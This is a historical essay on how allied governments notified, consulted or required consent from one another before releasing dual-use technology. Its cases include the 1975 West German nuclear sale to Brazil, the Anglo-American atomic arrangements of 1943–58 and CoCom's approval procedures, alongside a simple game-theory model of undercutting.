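# Advance Notice and Consultation Between Allied Governments on Releasing Dual-Use Technologies

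## What notice, consultation and consent between allies mean

Allied countries often produce the same sensitive technology, and their companies compete to sell it. Since the 1940s their governments have made arrangements, some by treaty and some by informal understanding, to tell or ask each other before they release it. The arrangements differ mainly in how early a partner hears of a decision and what effect its objection has. The first arrangements covered atomic information. By 2026 governments faced the same question over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

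West Germany's 1975 nuclear sale to Brazil put it at odds with three allies. On 27 June, West Germany and Brazil signed an agreement for eight nuclear power plants over 15 years and the technology of the full uranium fuel cycle. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the agreement's long-run value at about DM 12 billion. The fuel cycle was the contentious part. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for reactor fuel and to far higher levels for a bomb. Reprocessing used fuel extracts plutonium, which can also serve either purpose. Brazil had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons.

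The US government asked West Germany to put off any decision on enrichment or reprocessing until the main supplier countries had met to discuss common limits. Two senior US officials, Iklé and Vest, warned in *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the sale could rule out any such limits. The West German ambassador had brought his government's answer on 21 March. According to *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the answer was that the suppliers were unlikely to agree on much more and that the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry" allowed no further delay. Four days later West Germany agreed to more talks, and three months after that it signed the deal.

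Britain and the Netherlands objected more successfully than the United States. Although the United States was by far the strongest of the three objectors, only the other two had a treaty under which West Germany needed their agreement. Together with West Germany they ran Urenco, a consortium that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. Brazil wanted centrifuges, but according to Bandarra, the British and the Dutch vetoed their export, so West Germany offered Brazil its own experimental jet-nozzle process instead.

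### Dual-use technology, export controls and release

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. Enrichment equipment is an obvious example. A less obvious one is the Vera-E, a Czech surveillance system that locates aircraft and ships from the signals they emit. Its maker, ERA, also sold systems with similar parts and technology for civilian airports, according to China Brief's *China Seeks Czech Military Technology Through Europe’s Backdoor*.

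An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed technology goes to a foreign country or person. Modern laws cover more than the shipment of goods. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) also covers brokering, technical assistance and transit.

A release is any decision that lets technology out, and it can take three forms:

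- **Licensing a sale.** The government knows the buyer and the item, and it can change its mind until the goods leave. The Czech government licensed the export of six Vera-E systems to China, a deal worth $57 million, and then revoked the licence after the United States protested, as the aviation magazine Flight International reported. (China Brief instead describes a refusal to issue the licence.)
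- **Publishing information.** There is no particular buyer, and nobody can take the information back.
- **Launching a product.** Here a company usually makes the decision, often for customers in many countries at once. It can later withdraw a service that runs on its own computers. If customers can download the product, the launch is as final as publication.

Allies also want notice of new restrictions that would cut them off from technology they have been receiving or expect to receive. One example is the US order of June 2026 that cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American AI company Anthropic.

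An ally that fears a cut-off may look for another supplier, as Brazil did in the 1970s. The State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* reported a Brazilian complaint that the United States could not firmly guarantee deliveries of nuclear fuel. The embassy was not wholly convinced, noting that Brazil had taken its first steps towards West Germany well before the dispute over fuel contracts, and that officials who already favoured the German option might have exaggerated the problem. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives the supply trouble more weight, saying it cemented Brazil's view of the United States as unreliable and strengthened the case for enriching uranium at home with another country's help.

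### From reporting afterwards to asking permission

The weakest obligation between allies is to report afterwards. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states (as of 2015) that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, relies on it. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), each state alone decides whether to allow a transfer. States send one another denial notices when they refuse a licence, but another member may still approve the sale, a practice known as undercutting. For the more sensitive items, a member that approves a transaction essentially identical to one refused by another member in the previous three years must tell all the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. By then the licence has been issued, and the objecting ally can complain, raise the matter at the next meeting, or change its own policy, which may mean selling too.

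Governments often report new restrictions afterwards as well. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists articles of the dual-use regulation that provide for publishing the measures member states have taken. A partner that learns of a measure through publication has mostly lost the chance to influence it.

Advance notice means telling another government of a decision before it takes effect, with no duty to wait for an answer. The West German note of March 1975 gave the Americans about three months' warning. An ally with that much time can protest, bargain, offer compensation or make threats, and the result depends on its influence over the seller. The Czech government stopped the sale of the Vera-E radar to China after what China Brief calls massive intervention by Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State. The cabinet's stated reason, Willoughby reports in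 *Government to halt export of radar system to China*, was that the sale did not serve Czech foreign policy interests. West Germany had more to lose, because its government expected the Brazilian agreement to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years.

An objection also loses force once the parties have signed a deal. President Carter, who took office in 1977, pressed West Germany much harder than his predecessor had, and asked it to withdraw from the deal or at least postpone it. Bandarra recounts that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's ministers started from the principle that agreements must be kept, so they looked for ways to make the deal safer, such as having a European consortium run the reprocessing plant.

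Consultation adds a duty to hear the other government's view before acting. The fullest statement of this duty is the 1956 report to NATO by three ministers, the Committee of Three, on how members should deal with one another outside military planning. The committee held that governments had to discuss a problem "before national positions become fixed", and that informing allies of decisions already taken, or seeking their support for them, was not enough. No member should adopt a firm policy on a matter that significantly affected the alliance without adequate advance consultation, unless circumstances made this "obviously and demonstrably impossible". A government that departed from a consensus should explain its reasons to the others.

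An ally that objects gets a hearing and, if it loses, an explanation. The committee accepted that final decisions stayed with national governments and promised, at a minimum, that no member would act without knowing what the others thought. Much then depends on when allies consult. The State Department's *Telegram from the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* records the American position that consultation should happen mainly before a crisis, since there may be no time for it once somebody has to act. According to a NATO account of political consultation in the alliance, some smaller members wanted the great powers to discuss high policy with them before settling it among themselves.

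Export-control law contains a narrower version of the same duty. EU Monitor describes how it applies in Northern Ireland, where British officials still follow the EU's dual-use rules. They can look up refusals by EU member states for essentially identical transactions and hold bilateral consultations with the state that refused about why it turned the buyer down.

Under a consent rule, a government may not act until every other government in the arrangement agrees. CoCom, the Western committee that controlled sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, required unanimity, as did the Urenco partners. The Urenco treaty, signed at Almelo in March 1970 and contained in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), created a Joint Committee with one representative and one vote for each of the three governments. Every decision required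 a unanimous vote. The committee had to decide on any proposal to transfer jointly developed information outside the three countries, to license its use there, or to export equipment or materials. A partner could withdraw only after the treaty had been in force for ten years, and then with a year's notice.

A consent rule, unlike a right to be informed, lets an objecting ally refuse an export or set conditions for approving it. After 1975 Brazil still needed enriched uranium from Urenco until its own plants worked. The Dutch at first refused to authorise the exports unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1978 the Dutch, British and West German governments agreed on weaker conditions: Brazil would store plutonium under West German supervision, the Dutch and the British could visit the facilities on request, and West Germany would notify the Netherlands of all movements of related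 material.

The veto also had weaknesses. It covered only what the three partners had developed together, so West Germany could replace the centrifuge with the jet nozzle. German officials thought that process too inefficient to be of much military use, but Bandarra notes that South Africa later used nozzle technology in making nuclear explosives. A government can also use a veto to serve its own interests, whatever they are. The Dutch worried about proliferation, but they were also planning an enrichment plant at Almelo that would need American fuel, and they feared that Washington would retaliate if they helped Brazil.

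### Reasons to give notice and reasons to withhold it

The most obvious reason for wanting notice is defence. American officials feared that China would use the Vera-E to track US ships and aircraft in the Taiwan Strait. A government that knows such a system is about to be transferred can change its tactics or obtain one to study. The US Defense Department bought a Vera-E for testing.

Notice also helps governments keep their controls consistent, because one country's terms of sale can make another's harder to defend. When Iklé heard the West German terms for Brazil, his first reaction concerned Iran. The United States had not agreed to let Iran store plutonium derived from American fuel, although Iran was a full party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If West Germany let Brazil, which was not a party, store plutonium without supplier oversight, the American position in Tehran would be awkward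 to defend. A government that knows what its partners have refused and what they are about to approve is also less likely to undercut them by accident.

However, each additional government that knows of a pending decision can leak it. A leak about a planned restriction does direct harm because buyers can stockpile before it starts. Consultation also takes time, and a government can ask for more of it as a polite way of blocking a sale. By March 1975, the West Germans had spent several months on talks about supplier policy and saw little prospect of a wider agreement.

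Commercial advantage is another concern, because the ally with a right to be consulted is often home to the competing bidder. An earlier West German offer to Brazil had lost to the American company Westinghouse, which built the country's first nuclear power plant. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, a history of Henry Kissinger's dealings with Brazil from 1974 to 1977, finds that as Secretary of State he wanted to accommodate Brazil's nuclear plans partly because American companies were interested in its market. A West German official could reasonably suspect that a US request for delay might also suit US industry. Czech arms manufacturers had a similar grievance over the Vera-E, and argued that firms in Britain and elsewhere had earlier sold fighter radars to China. Consent rules make the problem worse. In Bandarra's judgement, the need for agreement from all three Urenco governments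 made the West German nuclear industry less competitive.

### The undercutting problem in numbers

A simple game with made-up numbers illustrates the pull towards undercutting. Two allies can each sell a technology to the same buyer. An ally earns 10 if it sells alone and 5 if both sell. If either or both sell, each ally loses 8 in security. The table gives the first ally's result and then the second's.

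| | Second ally refrains | Second ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| **First ally refrains** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **First ally sells** | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If the second ally refrains, the first gets 2 from selling and 0 from refraining. If the second sells, the first gets −3 from selling and −8 from refraining. The first ally does better by selling in both cases, and so does the second. Both therefore sell and get −3 each, although both would prefer that neither sell.

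Allies usually face the same choice repeatedly, which changes the calculation. Suppose each ally refrains from selling until it detects a sale by the other, then sells in every later round. Let *k* be the number of rounds before detection, and let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government places on the next round relative to the present one. Continued restraint is worth 0. A government that sells first gains 2 in each of the first *k* rounds and loses 3 in every later round. The weighted gains total 2(1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *d*), and the weighted losses total 3*d*<sup>*k*</sup>/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds when the losses are at least as large as the gains, which simplifies to *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.4.

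If detection takes one round, *d* must be at least 0.4, which requires little patience. If it takes four rounds, *d* must be about 0.8. Governments under pressure at home may not be that patient. Schmidt, for example, took office in 1974 after a spy scandal and during an economic crisis, and wanted results as quickly as possible.

Early notice helps by reducing *k*. If a round lasts a month, a report within 60 days keeps *k* at about two, and *d* must then be at least 0.63. Notice before the sale reduces *k* to zero, because the partner can match the sale immediately and neither government gets a round of selling alone. Any value of *d* is then enough. This assumes honest notice, but a government that intends to profit from a quiet sale will not announce it. A duty to notify therefore needs to be backed by another way of discovering sales, such as intelligence or trade records.

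In the model, both allies also have the same stakes, which real allies seldom do. If *L* is the security loss, the condition for restraint becomes *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (10 − *L*)/5. A loss of 8 gives the threshold of 0.4, and a loss of 6 doubles it to 0.8. A government that values its own loss at less than 5 is better off when both sell than when neither does, so its ally's threat to sell will not deter it. The Czech Republic was arguably in this position over the Vera-E, since no EU state saw China as the direct military threat that the United States did. Compensation can make up the difference, but some Czech Social Democrats were angry at how little the Americans offered.

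Allies may also disagree about the danger itself, as West Germany and its critics did over Brazil's intentions and the military value of the jet nozzle. Consultation is more useful here than when their stakes are unequal, because an ally may have evidence that changes the estimate of *L*.

Finally, the model has no outside suppliers. If a third country will make the sale regardless of what the two allies do, both suffer the security loss anyway, and they only lose revenue by holding back. Kissinger declined to press West Germany hard in 1975 partly because he feared that "Paris would step in". Two years later Schmidt made the same argument to the Dutch, warning that Brazil might turn to France or the United States.

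## Atomic information: the United States, Britain and Canada, 1943 to 1958

Britain at first led the United States in research on an atomic bomb. In July 1941 a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. Its findings helped persuade President Roosevelt to expand the American effort that October, and he offered Churchill a joint project. The British hesitated, partly because they doubted American security. By 1943 the United States had the money and the factories, and Britain needed access to what the Americans were learning. Churchill obtained it through a secret agreement whose terms he considered the best he could get.

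### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces its five clauses in full. The bomb project appears in the text under its British code name, "Tube Alloys".

The two countries promised in the first clause never to use the weapon against each other, and in the second not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. In the third, they promised not to pass information to third parties "except by mutual consent". This third clause set no deadline for answering a request for consent and made no exception for publication. Read literally, "third parties" included the public as well as foreign governments.

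The fourth clause let the President decide what industrial or commercial benefits Britain could draw from the work after the war, because the United States was carrying most of the cost of production. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the President considered fair and just, so Britain had in effect accepted that its main competitor would set the terms of British entry into the market.

The fifth clause dealt with exchanges between the partners, and it became less generous as the information became more useful:

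- Members of a new Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything.
- Scientists working on the same part of the research would have "full and effective interchange".
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements case by case.

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, used the vaguer passages to limit what British scientists saw. Officials argued over the details until December 1943, when the first members of a British team of 19 reached the Los Alamos laboratory, according to a chronology from the British Academy. Under a later arrangement for a reactor in Canada, Groves let the Montreal laboratory have data from American research reactors, but nothing from the reactors that produced plutonium or on plutonium's chemistry.

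Canada did not sign the agreement. On the day it was signed, Churchill sent a copy to the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, and told him that Roosevelt had accepted a Canadian member on the committee (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Canada thus had a seat on the committee but no veto of its own under the second and third clauses.

The information clause had its first serious test in 1944, when American officials learned that Britain had secretly promised Hans von Halban, a physicist who had worked in Paris, that it would share nuclear information with France after the war. In return, Britain would have free use of French reactor patents. The United States and Canada objected that this broke the third clause, and Britain went back on its promise. The same clause restricted what Britain could tell the Commonwealth. *Evatt to Chifley*, a 1945 message between two Australian ministers,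 explained that the Dominions, the self-governing Commonwealth countries, could receive detailed information only if the United States agreed.

### The Combined Policy Committee

The committee sat in Washington and had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, was its chairman, which he learned on the morning of the first meeting. Its tasks were to agree the work programme, keep the project under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The agreement gave it no voting rule and left the governments in control of it. It met only eight times in its first two years.

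The Combined Policy Committee's most important business was British consent to the use of the bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes a quiet process. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know British views. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister who had long overseen the British project, discussed the matter a little. On 4 July Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that the members "took note" of an agreement between the two governments and recorded no conditions on date or target.

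Britain therefore had about nine weeks to answer. It gave its consent twelve days before the first atomic bomb test, and nothing suggests that it seriously considered refusing.

Participants at the same meeting also discussed whether to tell Stalin, a third party, about the bomb. Stimson reported that he had already advised Truman that, if the coming summit was going well, he might tell Stalin that work on a weapon was progressing and that the United States would soon try to use one. If Stalin asked for more, Truman could decline. The British heard this plan after Stimson had given his advice but before Truman acted on it.

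### The Smyth Report, August 1945

The first official publication on the bomb was a history of about 200 pages by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Groves commissioned it in April 1944. Smyth sent him an outline and a rough draft that August, and twelve chapters in February 1945.

Smyth worked to written rules on what the report could include. A fact first had to be important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States. It also had to meet at least one of four conditions:

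- Competent scientists already generally knew it.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, once they heard that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last condition was an estimate of how long secrecy would last. If a small team could discover something within a year, the United States would gain little by hiding it. The rules allowed most of the nuclear physics but excluded the design of the weapon, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. In a later account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Smyth recalled that Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, had checked the final draft against these rules paragraph by paragraph.

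The case for publishing anything was defensive. Stimson's diary for 1 August 1945, which Ptak (2008) reproduces, records that he and his advisers would all have preferred no report if they could have been sure of controlling what scientists said after the bomb became public. They could not, and Groves, whom Stimson called "a very conservative man", had concluded that a careful official account was the lesser evil. It would satisfy curiosity and show everyone who had worked on the project how much they could disclose. Stimson had doubts, and the draft was too long for him to read, so he put the decision off until the next day.

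British officials joined the discussion at the next meeting, on 2 August. The Americans consulted James Chadwick, who headed the British scientific mission, and Roger Makins of the British Embassy, both of whom were already in Washington. Chadwick had not yet read the manuscript and could not see why anyone would want to publish it, and when he read it he was alarmed. Groves and Conant, an American member of the committee, then met him and changed his mind. Chadwick then wrote that the project was unusual enough to need special treatment, and that publishing some facts might well be needed to keep the vital ones secret.

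The Americans had spent sixteen months preparing the text, but the British had a week at most to consider it before Truman approved publication on 9 August. Chadwick seems to have obtained an explanation but no changes. Britain had the legal right to refuse consent, but after the United States dropped the first bomb on 6 August, a refusal would have left the two governments with no agreed position on what thousands of scientists and engineers could say.

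The War Department gave copies to the press for use from the evening of 11 August. The British and Canadian information services issued their own statements on 12 and 13 August. Groves had second thoughts about one sentence, which alluded to fission products that interfere with a reactor's operation. He had it removed from the Princeton University Press edition, but the original version was already public.

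### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Few Americans knew of this promise. According to an editorial note in the State Department papers, responsible American officials had no authenticated text after Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. The American copy turned up years later among Roosevelt's papers, where someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, had to do with naval equipment.

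In November 1945, Truman, King and the new British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, tried to extend cooperation into peacetime by signing a short memorandum saying that they desired "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department official Arneson, describes the negotiations that followed. Two difficulties soon arose. The American members of the committee pointed out that a revised agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, which would make it public during talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted whether they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

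By April 1946 the British were complaining that cooperation was neither full nor effective. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime projects for the common effort and was entitled to the results. He also noted that the Americans were happy to cooperate over uranium ore, where they gained most. Truman replied that he had never understood the memorandum to cover the design and construction of plants, and that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic scientific information. A longer document that Groves and Anderson had signed at the time limited cooperation in roughly that way, so the two leaders had signed a phrase on which their officials had not really agreed.

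Congress then settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. It created a category of "restricted data" that covered atomic information in general, and it made no exception for wartime allies. When it took effect at the start of 1947, British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before.

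Congress did not know of the wartime promises when it passed the law that overrode them, because the administration had told only a handful of officials. The joint congressional committee on atomic energy first heard of the Quebec Agreement in an oral summary on 12 May 1947, almost four years after it was signed. Its members were furious to learn that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb. A Soviet spy had reported the agreement's terms to Moscow on 4 September 1943, about two weeks after the signing.

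### What the modus vivendi gave up

Britain's uranium still gave it a strong bargaining position. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally. Britain had no large plants to use its share, so its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the American members of the Combined Policy Committee met to prepare negotiations meant to "remove present misunderstandings" (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members*, 1947) and bring the United States more ore.

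The *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948, a temporary working arrangement, replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb and accepted ore allocations that, according to Arneson, gave the United States most of the available supply and reduced British stocks to current needs. In return, the US President no longer controlled British industry's commercial use of atomic energy, and Britain regained access to some information in nine agreed areas.

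This last concession was weaker than the wartime promise. Cooperation would continue only in areas the committee chose and only as far as each country's laws allowed, which for the United States meant the 1946 Act. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans were more restrictive in practice than the British would have liked.

The arrangement was also deliberately modest in form, recorded as a minute of a committee meeting. An informal and interim arrangement of this kind did not need the Senate's approval, according to American remarks prepared for the occasion, which included the line "This device seems to suit our book" (State Department atomic energy files). When an MP asked in 1949 what agreements existed, the Foreign Office minister replied that there were no formal ones, only arrangements made from time to time by the committee (Hansard, 1949). This informality spared both governments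 a public debate but left Britain with little to hold the Americans to.

Britain still built an atomic bomb after the United States cut it off. A small group of ministers decided to do so in January 1947, partly because of the American withdrawal, and Britain tested the bomb in October 1952. Britain regained access to American weapons information once it had shown that it could manage without it. Congress relaxed the Act in 1958, and that July the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange weapons information again.

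### The declassification conferences

The 1946 Act stopped the United States from giving Britain secrets, but the two countries could still agree to declassify information. They had reason to agree because Britain, Canada and the United States all held the results of the wartime project, and if one published a result, the others gained nothing by keeping it secret.

Officials and scientists from the three countries met in Washington in November 1947 for the first of a series of declassification conferences. They worked on a common guide that listed which subjects in atomic research could be published and which had to stay secret. Reviewers in each country could then judge papers by the same rules.

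This was a better procedure than the one Chadwick had faced in August 1945, because the governments could decide what was fit to publish before anyone had written the document. It still depended on all three countries keeping the remaining secrets. One of the British delegates in 1947, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, turned out in 1950 to have been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

Britain and the United States also coordinated the timing of some publications. After the war, each sent experts to study the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Americans gave the British team their more detailed records. According to the foreword to Atomic Archive's *Report of the British Mission to Japan*, the British published it by agreement at the same time as the corresponding American report. This was relatively easy to arrange because both teams were describing the same damage and neither was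 claiming a discovery.

### ZETA, 1957 to 1958

In 1957 Britain claimed a discovery with ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine at its atomic research centre, Harwell. ZETA passed a strong electric current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the current's magnetic field squeezed and heated the gas. The aim was to fuse deuterium nuclei, as a step towards a new source of power. Fusion releases neutrons, and ZETA's detectors registered neutrons soon after the machine began operating in August. The team believed the gas had reached between one and five million degrees.

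The press learned of the result in September, but Harwell could not publish it without American agreement. Fusion research was still secret in both countries, which by then were exchanging their results. American laboratories had smaller machines of the same general type, and British newspapers complained that Washington was holding back news of a British lead until American scientists had something of their own to announce. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, and the newspapers badly wanted a Western triumph to set against it.

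Britain and the United States published together in *Nature* on 25 January 1958, nearly five months after ZETA first produced neutrons. The ZETA paper appeared alongside results from another British machine and from Los Alamos. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. In the same issue, the American physicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out that known processes could not have heated the gas so much in so short a time.

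Spitzer's doubts were justified. Instabilities in the current can throw a small number of nuclei forward at high speed, and these produce neutrons when they strike others, so a gas can emit neutrons even when most of it is much cooler. Physicists had seen this in earlier machines. A group at Harwell tested for it by comparing the energies of neutrons leaving ZETA in different directions. The energies would have been the same in a uniformly hot gas, but they differed, so the nuclei producing the neutrons were moving mainly one way. Harwell withdrew its claim in May 1958, to considerable embarrassment.

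The Harwell team made the mistake before the Americans had any say over publication, so the joint timetable did not cause it. The five-month delay could even have helped, since it was probably long enough to carry out the neutron measurement. But the publication date depended on what the two governments could agree and on when the papers were ready, and the decisive test came only after publication. The leak and the quarrel over the delay had also turned a doubtful measurement into a matter of national prestige, which made a cautious announcement harder.

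Secrecy probably did more harm than the timing. It limited independent criticism to the few people with clearance, although some, like Spitzer, were very good critics. One clear benefit of joint publication was that readers saw the British claim, the American results and Spitzer's objection together. Britain and the United States opened almost all their fusion research to other countries' scientists in September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

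## CoCom: prior approval of sales to the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

While the United States was withholding atomic information from Britain, it was asking Britain and its other allies not to sell industrial goods to the Soviet Union. American officials had recognised by 1948 that their own export controls would not delay Soviet military modernisation if other industrial countries sold the same goods. They began talks with the governments receiving Marshall Plan aid, and in late 1949 these talks produced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom).

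CoCom started work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany, Canada and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia later brought the total to seventeen. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods CoCom controlled, stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally.

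CoCom had no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever written down their basic understanding. According to Raanan's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991), the members recorded their working procedures as footnotes to the lists of controlled goods. Several governments preferred this arrangement because they doubted that a peacetime embargo was legal or feared criticism at home. West German officials thought that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, since France and others would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

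CoCom had no treaty, so its decisions were recommendations that each government carried out under its own export laws. A secretariat of about thirty people worked in the compound of the American consulate in Paris, on a budget of about $500,000 in the mid-1980s. The secretariat could not inspect or punish anyone.

The committee kept three lists. The munitions list and the atomic energy list caused little argument, because most of the goods on them had an obvious military use. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers, machine tools and jet engines, and in the 1970s it had three parts. Under their agreement, members could sell goods in the first part only with an exception, goods in the second only up to fixed quantities, and goods in the third only if they tracked how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

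The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it to 170 items in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. In the 1970s it had about 150 items. Members reviewed the lists about every three years until 1985, and then a quarter of the dual-use list each year. A member had to submit a proposal at least four months before a review began, and the others could answer with counterproposals.

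Members had to agree unanimously to add an item to the control list or remove one. However, if Western companies had used an item commercially for five years, a proposal to remove it succeeded unless another member submitted a counterproposal. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*, a panel of the US National Academies accepted unanimity for additions but objected to it for removals. The panel argued that one government could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and that they might then enforce it carelessly.

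### Approval, notice and reporting

By the mid-1980s CoCom had five procedures for sales to the Soviet bloc, and the choice depended mainly on how advanced the item was. The report's chapter *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes them:

- **General embargo.** Every member had to approve the sale. The others had eight weeks to ask questions.
- **Favourable consideration.** Members still looked at each case, but they expected to approve it if it met conditions written into the list.
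- **The 45-day procedure.** Members decided once on a particular make and model. If they accepted it, later sales needed only a report, or nothing at all.
- **Notification.** The exporting government approved the sale itself and told CoCom 30 days before shipment.
- **Administrative exceptions.** The exporting government decided alone and sent CoCom monthly statistics, normally after the goods had left.

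CoCom combined a consent rule for the most sensitive goods with advance notice and later reporting for the rest. The reporting worked badly. According to *Export Controls* (1979), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, administrative exceptions accounted for about $100 million of exports a year, roughly half the value of the sales that CoCom approved individually. Only the major members had filed any reports since 1972, and their reports were on average 18 months late. American officials read the reports only cursorily, and GAO found no sign that anyone used them.

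### An exception request from start to finish

A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet steelworks in 1977 first had to apply to the French government, describing the machine, the buyer and the intended use. Companies could not approach CoCom themselves, so a government that disliked a sale could stop it at this point. If the French government supported the sale, it submitted an exception request to the other members through its delegation in Paris.

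A French computer with American parts also needed a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department. The United States was the only member that required such licences, which were an extraterritorial control because they applied American law to a French company's sale. Delays over these licences led at least three members to make their companies obtain one before applying for anything else.

Each government then studied the request. In Washington, the State Department passed it to the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments, among others. If officials disagreed, they could take the dispute to a deputy assistant secretary and then to a committee of assistant secretaries. Every department consulted had to agree on the American answer, so a single department could hold up a sale that fourteen other governments were ready to approve. Smaller countries had fewer government engineers and often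 asked people in industry for advice. Their governments removed confidential details first, but exporters still suspected that competitors were reading their applications.

Delegates met weekly to discuss requests, and the rules called for a decision 18 days after submission. If they had not decided by then, they took up the case again two weeks later. The requesting government could then allow further one-week extensions. A delegate could approve the sale, object to it, or reserve an opinion until a later meeting. Members could also ask for conditions, such as limiting who could use a computer or substituting a less powerful model.

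Delegates agreed on some grounds for exceptions. In a CoCom record in the CIA's files, Belgium, Britain and the United States propose allowing an embargoed sale only if refusal might damage an exporting country's economic or political stability. The Italian delegate wanted to add social stability. The American delegate agreed, but took damage to social stability to mean labour unrest serious enough to threaten the country. In practice members were much more permissive, and by the 1970s they were approving hundreds of routine sales a year.

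If all the members agreed, CoCom sent a favourable recommendation to the French government, which could license the sale. If they refused, the French could still go ahead by declaring the sale to be in their national interest. Members did this only about twelve times in CoCom's first thirty years. More often, governments kept difficult cases away from the committee. When Britain wanted to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it raised the sale directly with other governments at a high political level.

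The Americans seldom met the deadlines. In the first half of 1977 they decided 41 of 202 requests by the first discussion date and another 31 within the next two weeks. Some American export officials did not know the deadlines existed.

GAO then examined 76 requests that CoCom had settled in the second half of 1977. These included every refusal and withdrawal but only a sample of the approvals, so difficult cases are overrepresented. Requests that needed an American re-export licence took 189 days on average, and the others took 57. For requests submitted and approved in 1977, the difference was much smaller, 37 days against 29. Exporting governments also caused some of the delay. In five of the slowest cases, the original request lacked information, and the exporting government took between 85 and 266 days to supply it.

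### Requests and refusals

The Office of Technology Assessment published figures for four years. (Its chapter also gives 886 approvals for 1977, but only 836 agrees with the total.)

| Year | Requests | American requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
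| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Members refused 101 of 5,322 requests, or about 2 per cent. The United States made 42 per cent of the requests, and none of these was refused. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed.

These figures made the United States look hypocritical to its allies, but there are less damaging explanations. American companies led the world in computers, which made up at least half the value of approved exceptions in each year from 1973 to 1977, so they needed more exceptions than anyone else. They also had to satisfy their own government's controls, the strictest in CoCom, before a request went to Paris, so Washington had probably already stopped most of the weak American cases.

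Counting only refusals also understates the effect of the veto, because a government that expected an objection had good reason to withdraw its request. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million CoCom approved, and only about $1 million of the withdrawn total was American. Some of those sales may have failed for ordinary business reasons.

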